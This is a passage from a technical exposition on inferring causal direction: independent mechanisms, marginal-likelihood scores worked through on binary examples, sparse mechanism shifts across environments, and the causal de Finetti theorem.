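The thermodynamic argument requires that the input be prepared without knowledge of the mechanism, but designers have that knowledge and use it. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, describes a box with three entrances at the top and three exits at the bottom. A ball that enters at entrance 1 can leave by exit 2 or exit 3, and a ball that enters at entrance 2 or 3 always leaves by exit 1. If each of the four possible paths had a probability of 1/4, entrance 1 would have a probability of 1/2 because it has two exits, as if whoever dropped the ball had looked at the channels first. Janzing instead gives each entrance 1/3 and then divides that probability among its exits. This treats the choice of entrance as separate from the channels, which Janzing calls an inductive bias. It would be wrong for an agent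 who matched the inputs to the channels.

Photo software does this kind of matching when it equalises an image. It computes the histogram of brightness values and applies a curve that spreads them evenly. Suppose the histogram takes 1,000 bits to describe. The curve takes another 1,000 because it is the same histogram in cumulative form, so the causal factorization takes 2,000 bits. In the other direction, the distribution of the new brightness values is uniform, which takes almost no bits to describe, and the inverse curve takes 1,000, so the anticausal factorization is about half as long.

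Information-geometric causal inference, a method for pairs in which each variable determines the other, would also get this wrong. It scales both variables to run from 0 to 1 and averages log f′(x) over the distribution of the supposed cause, where f′ is the slope of the curve. If the slope and the distribution are unrelated, this average is typically negative, and the method infers that X causes Y. In the equalised photo, the slope equals the density of X, so the average is positive for any uneven histogram, and the method would infer that the new image caused the old one.

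Evolution can also tune mechanisms to their inputs. Weinberger and colleagues mention, in another context, that human vision infers shapes from shading on the assumption that light comes from above. A description of how the brain turns shading into perceived shape therefore contains information about where light usually comes from. But they also note that biologists often attribute the modularity of organisms to evolution, so selection can keep mechanisms separate too.

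Janzing and Schölkopf can answer that tuning is a causal link. In the photo example, an arrow leads from the source of the brightness values to the curve, and a graph that includes this arrow no longer implies that the source and the curve are independent. I think this answer preserves the principle that shared information needs a causal explanation, but the observer has to know about the tuning beforehand, so it doesn't justify causal inference from two columns of data alone.

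### Mechanisms of the same kind

Mechanisms can also share information because they belong to the same type. Lange and Kording imagine someone looking for the light in an unfamiliar room who expects a toggle switch but finds a push button. They will try the button, because similar objects tend to have similar effects. Since knowing one mechanism helps with another, Lange and Kording argue that it is often not useful to assume that mechanisms carry no information about each other, even if changing one does not change the others.

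The extreme case is a stationary time series, in which the same mechanism produces every step. Janzing and Schölkopf concede that independence "fails spectacularly" here. If the mechanism has a unique stationary distribution, the forward step determines the backward step, so the backward step is no more complex, up to a constant. An asymmetry returns if the series has a definite beginning. For example, if a particle starts at position z and steps right with probability q, the forward description needs z and q. The backward description needs both for the distribution of the final position, and it needs z again for the backward steps. If z and q take ten bits each, the forward description takes 20 bits and the backward description takes 30.

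When mechanisms share a type, one suggestion is to measure information relative to background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people share a lot of information because both people are human. Given a general description of the human genome, any further similarity suggests kinship. We could likewise count what switches usually do as background. The remaining information, such as which lamp each switch controls, could then be independent. But whether the mechanisms count as independent would then depend on what we choose as background.

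### The dispute over modularity

Philosophers discuss the claim about influence as modularity. Cartwright, in *Modularity*, argues against several economists and philosophers that causal systems need not be modular. To test whether one variable causes another, a researcher would like to vary one outside influence and hold all the others fixed. Modularity would guarantee that this is possible, but a system can contain causes and effects without allowing such a test.

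The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward connect the issue to the causal Markov condition. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argue that the condition is implicit in the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, so we can't give up one without the other. Cartwright (2002), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*, rejected both ideas and the connection. Cartwright's best-known counterexample is a factory process that yields a chemical and a pollutant together or not at all. If the process succeeds on 80% of the days the factory runs, the chemical and pollutant appear together with probability 0.8 on any such day, but the Markov condition implies 0.64. Adding a variable for whether the process succeeded that day would restore the condition, but Cartwright stipulates that there is no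 such further cause.

In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) admitted gaps in their first argument, rebuilt it and cast doubt on Cartwright's objections to the causal Markov condition. Their companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), adds that violations of the condition would also conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) replied that the proof is invalid and that its premise is that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

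In *Responses*, Woodward (2022) takes a more modest position than he did earlier, holding that principles of this kind can be reliable guides in our world without being necessary truths. Weinberger and colleagues treat modularity as a matter of degree. Two coupled springs are modular to the extent that heating one leaves the other's stiffness unchanged. If interfering with one gene reorganised an entire gene network, they would question whether it is useful to speak of the network's causal structure at all. This seems right to me, but it makes modularity an empirical question for each system.

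The dispute matters more for interventions than for description length, because mechanisms can be independent in influence without being independent in information, and vice versa. For example, two identical switches can be rewired separately although they share nearly all their information. Conversely, two parts that no one can alter separately may have unrelated settings, in which case the causal factorization still contains no redundancy.

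### Uncomputable probabilities, constants and units

Janzing and Schölkopf handle uncomputable probabilities by describing them only to a fixed accuracy. A single probability then takes about 10 bits at an accuracy of a thousandth and about 20 at a millionth. A distribution close enough to a Gaussian counts as one. However, no single accuracy is correct, and a coarse one hides any match in the later digits.

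They also describe a test that uses estimates instead of the true distributions. It estimates P(X) from the full sample and P(Y given X) from a subsample, which is chosen without using Y and to remove as much information about P(X) as possible. If X causes Y, the two estimates can share no more information than the subsample's x-values share with the estimate of P(X). Suppose the same 1,000 binary settings determine both P(X) and P(Y given X). The x-values of an ideal subsample of 1,000 observations would share only the subsample's length, about 10 bits, with the estimate of P(X). The two estimates would share 1,000 bits, so we should reject X → Y. This works even if the probabilities that the settings select are uncomputable.

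The additive constant, which depends on the choice of Turing machine, is harder to deal with. Janzing and Schölkopf compare the threshold for dependence to the cut-off in a statistical test, which is also arbitrary. This comparison is slightly generous, because a significance level fixes how often we reject a true hypothesis, and they give no such error rate for a threshold in bits. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf hope for a more physical definition of complexity, based on computers whose elementary steps are realistic particle interactions, but until there is one, small differences in complexity remain open to doubt.

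Small differences in description length also depend on the units. In the example with two Gaussians, the anticausal factorization had 20 redundant bits, 10 for the midpoint μ and 10 for the sigmoid's steepness. Standardising the variable to mean 0 and variance 1, as researchers often do, removes μ from both factors and leaves only 10 redundant bits. If we instead put zero at the midpoint and choose the unit that makes the steepness 1, the redundancy disappears and the two directions tie. Janzing and Schölkopf similarly note that it means little if two distributions peak at the same place, because people often define variables so that they are centred, but that several matching peaks at irregular positions are much better evidence.

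### When every graph fails

The independence postulate can rule out every candidate graph, whereas a method that only ranks the candidates puts one first even if all of them are wrong. Janzing and Schölkopf see the ability to reject every candidate as an advantage over the usual Bayesian comparisons, because such a rejection suggests that the list of candidates is incomplete.

The conclusion to draw from a violation depends on what we already know. If we know that X causes Y and the mechanisms still share many bits, the source and the machine may, for example, have the same designer. If we don't know the direction and the postulate fails in both, a hidden cause, selection and feedback are all possible. A hidden cause becomes the better explanation if the postulate holds once we add one to the graph, as it did for the two noisy copies of a random string.

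An observer with only the two columns of data would get no such warning in the cases of the equalised photo and the deleted weather stations. In both, the reversed graph satisfies the postulate, so the observer would accept the wrong direction.

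## Marginal likelihood as a test of causal direction

The comparisons of description length so far mostly assumed we know the true distributions, but a researcher has only a sample. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2024) scores each causal direction from a sample by its **marginal likelihood**, which is the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over a prior on the model's parameters.

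The more familiar score is the maximum likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters. It can't identify the causal direction if the models are flexible, because every joint distribution can be written both as p(x)p(y|x) and as p(y)p(x|y). Some model of Y → X therefore fits the data as well as the best model of X → Y.

The marginal likelihood can still differ, because it depends on how much of the prior lies on parameters that fit well:

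p(D given M) = ∫ p(D given θ, M) × p(θ given M) dθ

Here D is the data, M is the model of one direction, and θ denotes its parameters. If we consider both directions equally likely before seeing the data, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods gives the posterior odds between them.

### Eight observations of two binary variables

Suppose we observe eight pairs of binary values:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
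|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| X = 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The best-fitting model of X → Y sets P(X = 1) to 1/2, P(Y = 1 given X = 0) to 0 and P(Y = 1 given X = 1) to 1/2. It gives these eight pairs, in their observed order, a probability of (1/2)⁸ × 1 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/4,096. The best-fitting model of Y → X sets P(Y = 1) to 1/4, P(X = 1 given Y = 0) to 1/3 and P(X = 1 given Y = 1) to 1, and it gives them the same probability.

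Now let each of the three parameters have its own uniform prior between 0 and 1. Averaged over this prior, the probability of a particular sequence with a zeros and b ones is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. For X → Y, the X column contributes 4! 4! / 9! = 1/630. The Y-values contribute 4! 0! / 5! = 1/5 where X = 0, and 2! 2! / 5! = 1/30 where X = 1. The marginal likelihood is the product, 1/94,500. For Y → X, the three factors are 1/252, 1/105 and 1/3, with product 1/79,380. The odds are 25 to 21 in favour of Y → X, a probability of 54%.

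The preference for Y → X disappears if we put a uniform prior on the joint table instead of separate priors on the three parameters. Every set of four cell probabilities that sum to 1 is then equally likely, and the marginal likelihood is 3! × (4! 0! 2! 2!) / 11! = 1/69,300 in both directions. The data are the same, so the preference came from the prior.

With uniform priors on each conditional, the two marginal likelihoods differ only in a divisor. For X → Y the divisor is (4 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 25, from the totals of X, and for Y → X it is (6 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 21, from the totals of Y. The smaller divisor gives the higher marginal likelihood, so the method always picks the variable with the more uneven split, here Y, as the cause. Under these priors, the effect's probability is a weighted average of two random numbers, so it tends to lie closer to one half than the cause's probability does.

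More data in these proportions would hardly help. If every count were 100 times as large, the ratio would rise from 1.19 to 1.33. It can never exceed 4/3, so the probability of Y → X would stay below 58%. Both models can fit any table, so with a large sample the only remaining difference is the density that each prior gives to the true distribution.

### The marginal likelihood as a code length

For any probability distribution over possible data sets, there is a code that describes a data set D in about −log₂ p(D) bits. Under each causal direction, the marginal likelihoods of all possible data sets of a given size sum to 1, so they form such a distribution. The negative log marginal likelihood is therefore a code length, and choosing the direction with the higher marginal likelihood means choosing the shorter description of the data.

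| Prior | Direction | Marginal likelihood | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on each conditional | X → Y | 1/94,500 | 16.53 bits |
| Uniform on each conditional | Y → X | 1/79,380 | 16.28 bits |
| Uniform on the joint table | Either | 1/69,300 | 16.08 bits |

Eight pairs are too few for any of these codes to save space, since writing the pairs out takes only 16 bits. A code tuned to the best-fitting parameters would take 12 bits, but the receiver would need those parameters to decode it.

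Dhir and colleagues note in an appendix that the code length has two parts. The first is the average number of bits needed for the data when the parameters come from the posterior, which is the prior updated on the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the prior, which measures in bits how much the data changed the prior. The two parts are 14.28 and 2.25 bits for X → Y, and 14.17 and 2.11 bits for Y → X. The divergence is large for a model with many parameters that have to be set precisely, so the marginal likelihood penalises complexity without a separate count of parameters.

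An ordinary two-part code is less efficient because it uses bits to specify one parameter value when many nearby values would work almost as well. Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025) describe how bits-back coding recovers those bits in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*. The sender draws the parameters at random in a way that encodes other information, which the receiver can recover afterwards. If the sender draws from the posterior, the net code length is the negative log marginal likelihood. Drawing from an approximation adds the divergence between the approximation and the posterior.

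Because the priors on the mechanisms are independent, the code for Y given X can use the x-values but not anything they reveal about P(X). Marx and Vreeken's two-part code had the same restriction.

### Score equivalence

According to *Dirichlet Bayesian Network Scores and the Maximum Relative Entropy Principle* (2017), uniform priors on each conditional give the K2 score, which Cooper and Herskovits introduced in 1991 for learning networks of many variables. Researchers at the time mostly wanted to find a network's Markov equivalence class, and for that purpose a preference between X → Y and Y → X is a defect.

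*Learning Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman and Geiger 2013, originally from 1995) requires **likelihood equivalence**, also called score equivalence, which means that Markov equivalent graphs must have the same marginal likelihood on every data set. This follows from the definition if a graph represents only a set of independences, because X → Y and Y → X are then the same hypothesis. If the arrows represent causes, the two graphs are different hypotheses and likelihood equivalence becomes an assumption, which Heckerman and Geiger still found reasonable for causal networks in many domains.

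They also show what goes wrong with uniform conditionals. Write θₓ for P(X = 1) and θᵧ for P(Y = 1). If we take the uniform prior for X → Y and rewrite it in the parameters of Y → X, its density becomes proportional to

θᵧ(1 − θᵧ) / [θₓ(1 − θₓ)].

In the new parameters, θₓ is a mixture of P(X = 1 given Y = 1) and P(X = 1 given Y = 0), weighted by θᵧ. The density therefore doesn't split into separate factors for P(Y) and P(X given Y), so learning about one would change our beliefs about the other.

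Dirichlet priors on the joint table, a standard family that includes the uniform prior, do split in both directions. The uniform table prior makes P(Y = 1 given X = 0) and P(Y = 1 given X = 1) uniform and gives the cause the density 6θₓ(1 − θₓ), which mildly favours values of θₓ near 1/2. The two priors in the worked example differ only in this density for the cause. Both treat the mechanisms as independent, so we can't use the principle of independent mechanisms to choose between them.

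For Gaussian variables, Heckerman and Geiger derive a score-equivalent marginal likelihood, called BGe, from a normal–Wishart prior on the joint distribution. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026), a study of errors due to hidden common causes, still uses this score and treats Markov equivalent graphs as indistinguishable.

### When two directions can tie

Dhir and colleagues have the opposite aim of separating Markov equivalent graphs, and they ask when the marginal likelihood can do so. Their **Bayesian causal model** consists of a graph, a set of allowed distributions for each mechanism and a prior over those distributions. The prior is **separable** if it is a product of independent priors, one per mechanism. They require separable priors for both causal directions as the Bayesian form of the principle of independent mechanisms, and they cite a "causal de Finetti" theorem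 as the most direct argument for this requirement.

Suppose the models of X → Y and Y → X can express the same joint distributions, so that maximum likelihood can't distinguish them. We can then translate the prior of each model into the factorization of the other, as Heckerman and Geiger did for the binary pair. The two models are **separable-compatible** if both translated priors are still separable. Dhir and colleagues prove that the two marginal likelihoods can be equal on every data set only if the models are separable-compatible.

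The proof uses a theorem by Hewitt and Savage, which implies that the probabilities a model assigns to data sets of every size determine its prior over joint distributions. So if the marginal likelihoods always agree, the two models have the same prior over joint distributions. Translating the prior for X → Y then gives the prior for Y → X, which is separable by assumption. The same argument works in the other direction.

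The condition is necessary for a tie but not sufficient. For example, the uniform table prior for X → Y and a Dirichlet prior that favours more even tables for Y → X both translate into separable priors, but the scores would still differ. When the condition fails, the theorem guarantees only that some data sets get different scores, not that the true direction gets the higher one.

For a linear Gaussian pair, the marginal likelihood generally favors one causal direction unless the prior belongs to the normal–Wishart family. But the result depends on the variances of the variables, so a change of units can reverse it. Dhir and colleagues therefore recommend scaling both variables to mean 0 and variance 1. In Hoover's example, the slope is then about 0.71 and the noise variance 1/2 in both directions. If both models use the same prior on the slope and noise variance, their marginal likelihoods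 are always equal.

### The probability of error

If the data really come from one of the two models, each with probability 1/2, Dhir and colleagues can calculate how often the higher marginal likelihood picks the wrong one:

P(error) = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over data sets, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same collection of data sets. It is 1 when the models never produce the same data, so there are no errors in choosing between them, and 0 when the models are identical, so the choice is no better than chance.

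In the binary models with uniform conditionals, suppose X causes Y and P(X = 1) = t, with t at least 1/2. With unlimited data, the method errs whenever P(Y = 1) is further from 1/2 than t is, which happens with probability (1 − t)/t. That is 25% for t = 0.8 and 67% for t = 0.6. Averaged over t, the error probability is 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 39%. So even if the mechanisms were drawn from exactly these priors, their independence would make the method only somewhat better than guessing.

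The formula assumes that the models are right. When they are wrong, the true error probability differs from the calculated one by at most the average of two total variation distances, one for each causal direction, between the model's distribution over data sets and the true one. This is because the method gives the wrong answer on a fixed collection of data sets for each direction, and the distance limits how much the probability of that collection can differ between the model and the truth. If both distances were 0.05, the error probability would be off by at most five percentage points. For real data nobody knows these distances, and the bound is almost useless when they are close to 1, as they can be.

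### Flexible models of continuous variables

In 2000, Nir Friedman and Iftach Nachman were the first to compare two variables in this way. They used Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions that usually give similar outputs for nearby inputs. But the prior added little, because their model was in effect an additive-noise model, and the likelihood alone identifies the direction in such models, as Dhir and colleagues point out.

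*Probabilistic latent variable models for distinguishing between cause and effect* (Stegle, Janzing and colleagues, 2010) removed the restriction by letting the effect be any function of the cause and an independent noise term, which need not be additive, and putting a general prior on the function. Dhir and colleagues see this method as the closest forerunner of their own, but they object that its justification rests loosely on Kolmogorov complexity, which leaves the influence of the model and the prior unclear.

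Their own model is a Gaussian process latent variable model. For X → Y, it generates each x-value by passing a hidden Gaussian number through a random function and adding a little noise. It generates each y-value in the same way from x and a second hidden number. Because the hidden number passes through the function together with x, the size and shape of the noise in Y can vary with x. The model of Y → X uses the same priors with the variables swapped.

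Data sets drawn from the two models look different. If Y is a wavy function of X, one value of Y can come from several values of X, so P(X given Y) often has several humps while P(Y given X) has one. Dhir and colleagues simulated 100 data sets of 1,000 observations each and found no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. This is far better than in the binary case, because the joint distribution contains much more evidence of the causal direction when it is generated from random smooth functions than from three probabilities.

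Their argument that the model isn't separable-compatible falls slightly short of a proof. They show for one kind of Gaussian process that one of the two anticausal factors depends on the hidden numbers of both mechanisms, but they only consider it very unlikely that the other factor depends on neither. The integrals are also too hard to compute exactly, so the method replaces the marginal likelihood with a lower bound and uses the best-fitting settings of the Gaussian process instead of averaging over them. If the bound is looser in one direction than in the other, the difference affects the comparison.

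Gaussian processes become slow on large samples, so Tran and colleagues use small neural networks that output the mean and spread of the effect for each value of the cause. They encode the cause with a standard Gaussian. Because they first scale both variables to variance 1, this part of the code has the same length whichever variable is treated as the cause, so only the conditional distributions affect the comparison. A better code would save bits on a cause whose distribution has two sharp peaks, but the comparison leaves out that saving. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their choice can favour causes that look more Gaussian.

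### A prior in place of a guarantee

Methods with restricted models guarantee that a large enough sample will reveal the causal direction if the data fit the model's assumptions, such as linearity with non-Gaussian noise. A flexible model with a prior offers only a probability of error, and critics can object that this probability depends on the choice of prior.

Dhir and colleagues reply that a hard restriction is also a prior, which gives zero probability to every distribution outside the restricted class. The guarantee holds only if the true distribution lies inside that class. Otherwise, both directions may fit about equally badly. A softer prior can treat additive noise as likely without ruling out everything else. They report that their model beat its competitors on four of five collections of cause–effect pairs.

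This reply is right about what the guarantee is worth, but it overlooks that additive noise is easier to check than a prior over joint distributions. A researcher can fit a curve in each direction, test whether the residuals are independent of the input, and reject both directions if neither passes. A single data set comes from a single joint distribution, so it offers little evidence on whether the prior was sensible. Comparing two marginal likelihoods also can't reject both directions, the weakness that Janzing and Schölkopf saw in Bayesian comparisons.

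### More than two variables

With two variables there are two directions to compare, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops. *Continuous Bayesian Model Selection for Multivariate Causal Discovery* (Dhir, Sedgwick and colleagues, 2025) avoids scoring them one by one. Its method reads the graph off the settings of a Gaussian process model and adjusts those settings gradually to raise the marginal likelihood, with a penalty for loops. The accompanying conference poster, *Bayesian Model Selection for Multivariate Causal Discovery*, reports that the method outperformed its competitors on simulated graphs of 50 variables. It also reports that the method was less accurate than one that scores graphs separately, and attributes the loss to the gradual search. *SVI-DAG* (2026) similarly replaces yes-or-no arrows with numbers between 0 and 1 during its search, but it approximates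 the probabilities of many graphs, whereas the Gaussian process method returns a single best graph.

Other recent work keeps a restricted model and uses Bayesian methods to search or to measure uncertainty. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. For each causal order, it regresses every variable on the earlier ones and scores the residuals. The multivariate marginal likelihoods cancel out, so the method has to estimate only one-dimensional ones. *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025) studies linear Gaussian models in which every variable has the same noise variance. In Hoover's example, the noise variances are both 1 in the causal direction but 2 and 1/2 in the other, so the equal-variance assumption is enough to identify the direction. Scaling both variables to variance 1 would erase the difference between the two directions.

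In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Dhir, Ashman and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to output the probabilities of the possible graphs for a new data set, without computing the marginal likelihood. They train it on many data sets simulated from known graphs, with each mechanism drawn independently. When the data don't determine the direction, a well-trained network should divide its probability between the candidates. The simulator replaces an explicit prior, so a preference like the one for unevenly split causes would come from how it draws mechanisms.

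## Sparse changes between environments as evidence of causal direction

When two flexible models fit a single data set equally well, only their priors can favour one causal direction. With data from several environments, we can also check which factorization changes less between them. Under the **sparse mechanism shift hypothesis** of Schölkopf and colleagues, this should be the causal one, because a small change that alters only a few mechanisms may still change many or all factors in any other factorization.

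### One parameter or three

Let X be 1 for a high weather station and 0 for a low one, and let Y be 1 for a cold station and 0 for a mild one. The first country in the table is the one from the earlier example, where half the stations are high, and the other two are new.

| | First country | Second country | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
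| P(Y = 1 given X = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| P(Y = 1) | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| P(X = 1 given Y = 1) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| P(X = 1 given Y = 0) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Between the first two countries, only one of the three causal parameters changes, but all three anticausal parameters do. If k countries differ only in their share of high stations, the causal factorization needs k + 2 numbers: one share for each country and two probabilities that apply everywhere. The anticausal factorization needs 3k. For ten countries, the totals are 12 and 30.

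The third country has as many high stations as the first, but its low stations are colder. Again, one causal parameter changes, while all three anticausal parameters change.

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that for any two variables with X → Y, a change in either P(X) or P(Y given X) changes both P(Y) and P(X given Y). So if exactly one mechanism changes, the causal direction is identifiable without assuming linearity or a particular form of noise.

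The proof assumes faithfulness, which here excludes changes that happen to cancel. Suppose that in the first country the two probabilities of cold went from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3. P(Y = 1) would stay at 0.55, so one factor would change in each factorization and the comparison would be a tie.

*Causal Discovery from Changes* (Tian and Pearl, 2001) describes an earlier method, which uses only the variables whose marginal distributions change when a single mechanism changes. Between the first and third countries, the share of cold stations changes but the share of high stations doesn't, which points to temperature as the effect. Between the first and second countries, both shares change, so we would also need to know which mechanism changed to infer the direction. We don't need to know this if we also compare the conditional distributions.

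### Independent mechanisms can all change at once

Even if mechanisms change independently of one another, shifts between environments are sparse only when each mechanism changes fairly rarely. Suppose a system has ten mechanisms, and each changes between two environments with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average, nine of them change. If the probability is 0.1 instead, only one changes on average, although the changes are just as independent.

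One reason to expect sparse changes is that a simple action often affects only one mechanism. In the rolling-ball experiment from *Phenomenological Causality*, an older child tends to release the ball from higher up, which changes only the distribution of starting positions. But two countries or two decades can differ by many such actions, so whether real shifts are sparse is an empirical question.

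Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024) point out in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* that mechanisms can satisfy independence by all changing in every environment, or by never changing, and that neither case helps us find the causal structure. Perry and colleagues' basic assumption excludes these two extremes, but it requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one stays the same, which is much weaker than the word "sparse" suggests.

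### The Mechanism Shift Score

Perry and colleagues extend the comparison to any number of variables. Their method starts with a Markov equivalence class, which independence tests can find. For each graph in the class, it tests whether each variable's distribution given its direct causes in that graph differs between each pair of environments. The graph's **Mechanism Shift Score** is the number of differences, and the method chooses the graph with the lowest score.

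For the three countries, X → Y has a score of 4, because one mechanism differs between the first and second countries, one between the first and third, and two between the second and third. Y → X has a score of 6, because both of its factors differ in all three comparisons.

The true graph never has a higher score than any other graph in the class. Under faithfulness, if a variable's true mechanism changes, its conditional distribution given any set of other variables also changes. A wrong graph therefore has every change that the true graph has, and may have more.

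The main theorem gives the probability that the true graph is the only one with the lowest score. If every mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between two environments, this probability is at least

1 − M × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋,

where M is the number of graphs in the class, n is the number of environments, and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. To derive the bound, Perry and colleagues divide the environments into n/2 separate pairs. A wrong graph reverses at least one arrow, so for some variable it leaves out a true cause or conditions on an effect. It gets a higher score if that variable's mechanism stays the same while the mechanism of the misplaced cause or effect changes. In each pair, this happens with probability ρ(1 − ρ). The power in the formula bounds the probability that it happens in none of the pairs, and multiplying by M allows for every graph in the class.

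For two variables, M is 2. A 95% guarantee then takes 26 environments if ρ is 0.5, and 80 if ρ is either 0.1 or 0.9. The fewest environments are needed when half the mechanisms change, and very rare changes are as unhelpful as very frequent ones. The bound is also higher than necessary. With two variables, any pair of environments in which exactly one mechanism differs settles the direction, so ten environments give about 97% at ρ = 0.5.

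The theorem assumes that all environments share one causal graph, that the mechanisms change independently of one another, and that faithfulness holds. Hidden common causes may differ between environments but must be constant within each one. The theorem also assumes that we know the equivalence class and can tell without error which distributions changed.

Comparing the environments in pairs is important to the method. Huang and colleagues had earlier pooled all the data and added the environment to the graph as an extra variable. In the weather example, this variable would have arrows to both altitude and temperature, because each mechanism changes somewhere among the three countries. The pooled independence tests then can't orient the arrow between altitude and temperature, even though the first two countries alone would be enough. The pooled tests do worse as environments are added, because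 it becomes more likely that every mechanism has changed at least once.

### Simulations and a protein network

Perry and colleagues first simulated an ideal case in which the method is given exactly which distributions changed. They used random graphs of six variables and changed half the mechanisms in each environment. With enough environments, the score recovered the whole graph, while the pooled method recovered only the equivalence class. Learning was slower when shifts were very rare or very frequent, as the theorem predicts.

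With finite samples, the result depends on the statistical test. Perry and colleagues simulated nonlinear relations in three environments with 500 observations each. A kernel-based test, which doesn't assume a particular form of relation, gave the best balance between orienting many arrows and orienting them correctly. A test based on linear correlation did noticeably worse. An older pairwise method by Ghassami and colleagues, which counts the changed parameters of a linear model, did only slightly worse than the kernel-based test.

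They also tried replacing the yes-or-no count with 1 minus the test's p-value. This oriented more arrows but made more mistakes. An unchanged mechanism has a random p-value between 0 and 1, so chance breaks ties that the count would have left unresolved.

In simulations with two variables, the kernel test usually oriented the arrow when one mechanism had changed, and usually left it undirected when neither or both had. When the noise was multiplicative, the tests often failed to detect changes in P(Y given X). The method could then find the right direction even when both mechanisms had changed, because it detected only one of the changes. This success was accidental, since failing to detect a change in an anticausal factor could lead to the wrong direction in the same way.

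Perry and colleagues tested the score on real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine experimental conditions. They took the 17 connections of a published network, removed the directions, and used the score to restore them. Most of the restored directions matched the published ones. But in the chosen graph, an average of about 8.9 of the 11 mechanisms changed between each pair of conditions, which satisfies the formal assumption but is hardly sparse. The published network is also not a reliable standard for comparison, because protein networks contain feedback loops and other methods give different directions for some of its connections.

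### The causal de Finetti theorem

The Mechanism Shift Score measures whether mechanisms change, but not whether their changes are related. In *Causal de Finetti*, Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022) infer causal direction from whether the changes are related, and their method works even if every mechanism changes.

They start from **exchangeability**. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Suppose someone picks a country at random and shows us its stations one by one in random order, without naming the country. The order of the stations doesn't matter, but they aren't independent. If the first station is high, the country is more likely to be mountainous, so the second station is more likely to be high too. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of binary observations has this form, with a hidden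 parameter drawn once and observations that are independent given that parameter.

Guo and colleagues consider an infinite exchangeable sequence of pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) and add one condition. Once we know the first n values of X, the first n values of Y must not help us predict the next value of X. They prove that the joint distribution then has the form

P(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) = ∫∫ ∏ p(yᵢ given xᵢ, ψ) p(xᵢ given θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ),

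where the product runs over the n pairs and the hidden parameters θ and ψ are statistically independent. In the weather example, θ is a country's share of high stations, and ψ consists of its two probabilities of cold. Independence of mechanisms now means that knowing a country's share of high stations doesn't help us predict how altitude affects temperature there. Unlike algorithmic independence, this is a claim about many countries and has no meaning for a single fixed pair of mechanisms.

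The added condition can identify the causal direction. Suppose half of all countries are like the first one in the table and half are like the second. We pick a country at random and observe two of its stations. If the first station is high, the second is high with probability 0.41, whether the first is cold or mild, because altitude has the same effect on temperature in every country.

The condition fails with the variables swapped. When the first station is cold, the second is cold with probability 0.49 if the first is high and 0.42 if it is low. The first station's altitude adds information because a high station makes the more mountainous country more likely, and that country has more cold stations. We can therefore reject Y → X.

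If every country were like the first, the second station would be cold with probability 0.55 whatever we knew about the first station. The condition would then hold in both directions, so it could not identify the causal direction. The theorem still applies to such independent sampling, but θ and ψ are then constants, which are trivially independent.

Identifying the direction this way also depends on faithfulness. If each country's four joint probabilities were drawn from the uniform prior on the joint table, the parameters would be independent in both factorizations, and no number of countries would identify the direction, even though every country was different. Guo and colleagues' identifiability result excludes such cases by assumption.

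Dhir and colleagues require independent priors on θ and ψ. With one data set, this independence is a belief we can't test, because the data come from a single draw of the two parameters. Data from many environments let us check whether the parameters vary independently.

### Later work on exchangeable mechanisms

The identifiability result of Guo and colleagues required both mechanisms to vary. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that variation in either one is enough, as in the example with two kinds of country. The paper also connects this result to methods that recover hidden sources from mixed signals, such as brain scans. These methods usually need the sources to vary while the mixing process stays fixed, but the paper shows that for one such method, the mixing process can vary instead.

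Exchangeability also changes how we predict the effect of an intervention, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Do Finetti*. Suppose high stations are cold with probability 0.9 in half of all countries and 0.5 in the other half. If someone raises a city in an unknown country to a high altitude, it will be cold with probability 0.70. If we have seen a high station in that country and it was cold, the probability rises to 0.76. Under independent sampling, that observation would make no difference. *Do Finetti* derives a general formula for such effects and gives an algorithm that estimates them while it searches for the graph.

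Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, argue that even an ordinary data set of two variables is usually better described as exchangeable, because we don't know its mechanism or the distribution of its hidden influences. They add a hidden variable for each observation and classify 74.4% of the data sets in a well-known collection of real cause–effect pairs as exchangeable. Treating data as exchangeable may help in designing realistic simulations, but it doesn't turn one data set into many environments. Brogueira and Figueiredo acknowledge that we can't test the condition in the theorem with a single exchangeable sequence.

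### Dense shifts

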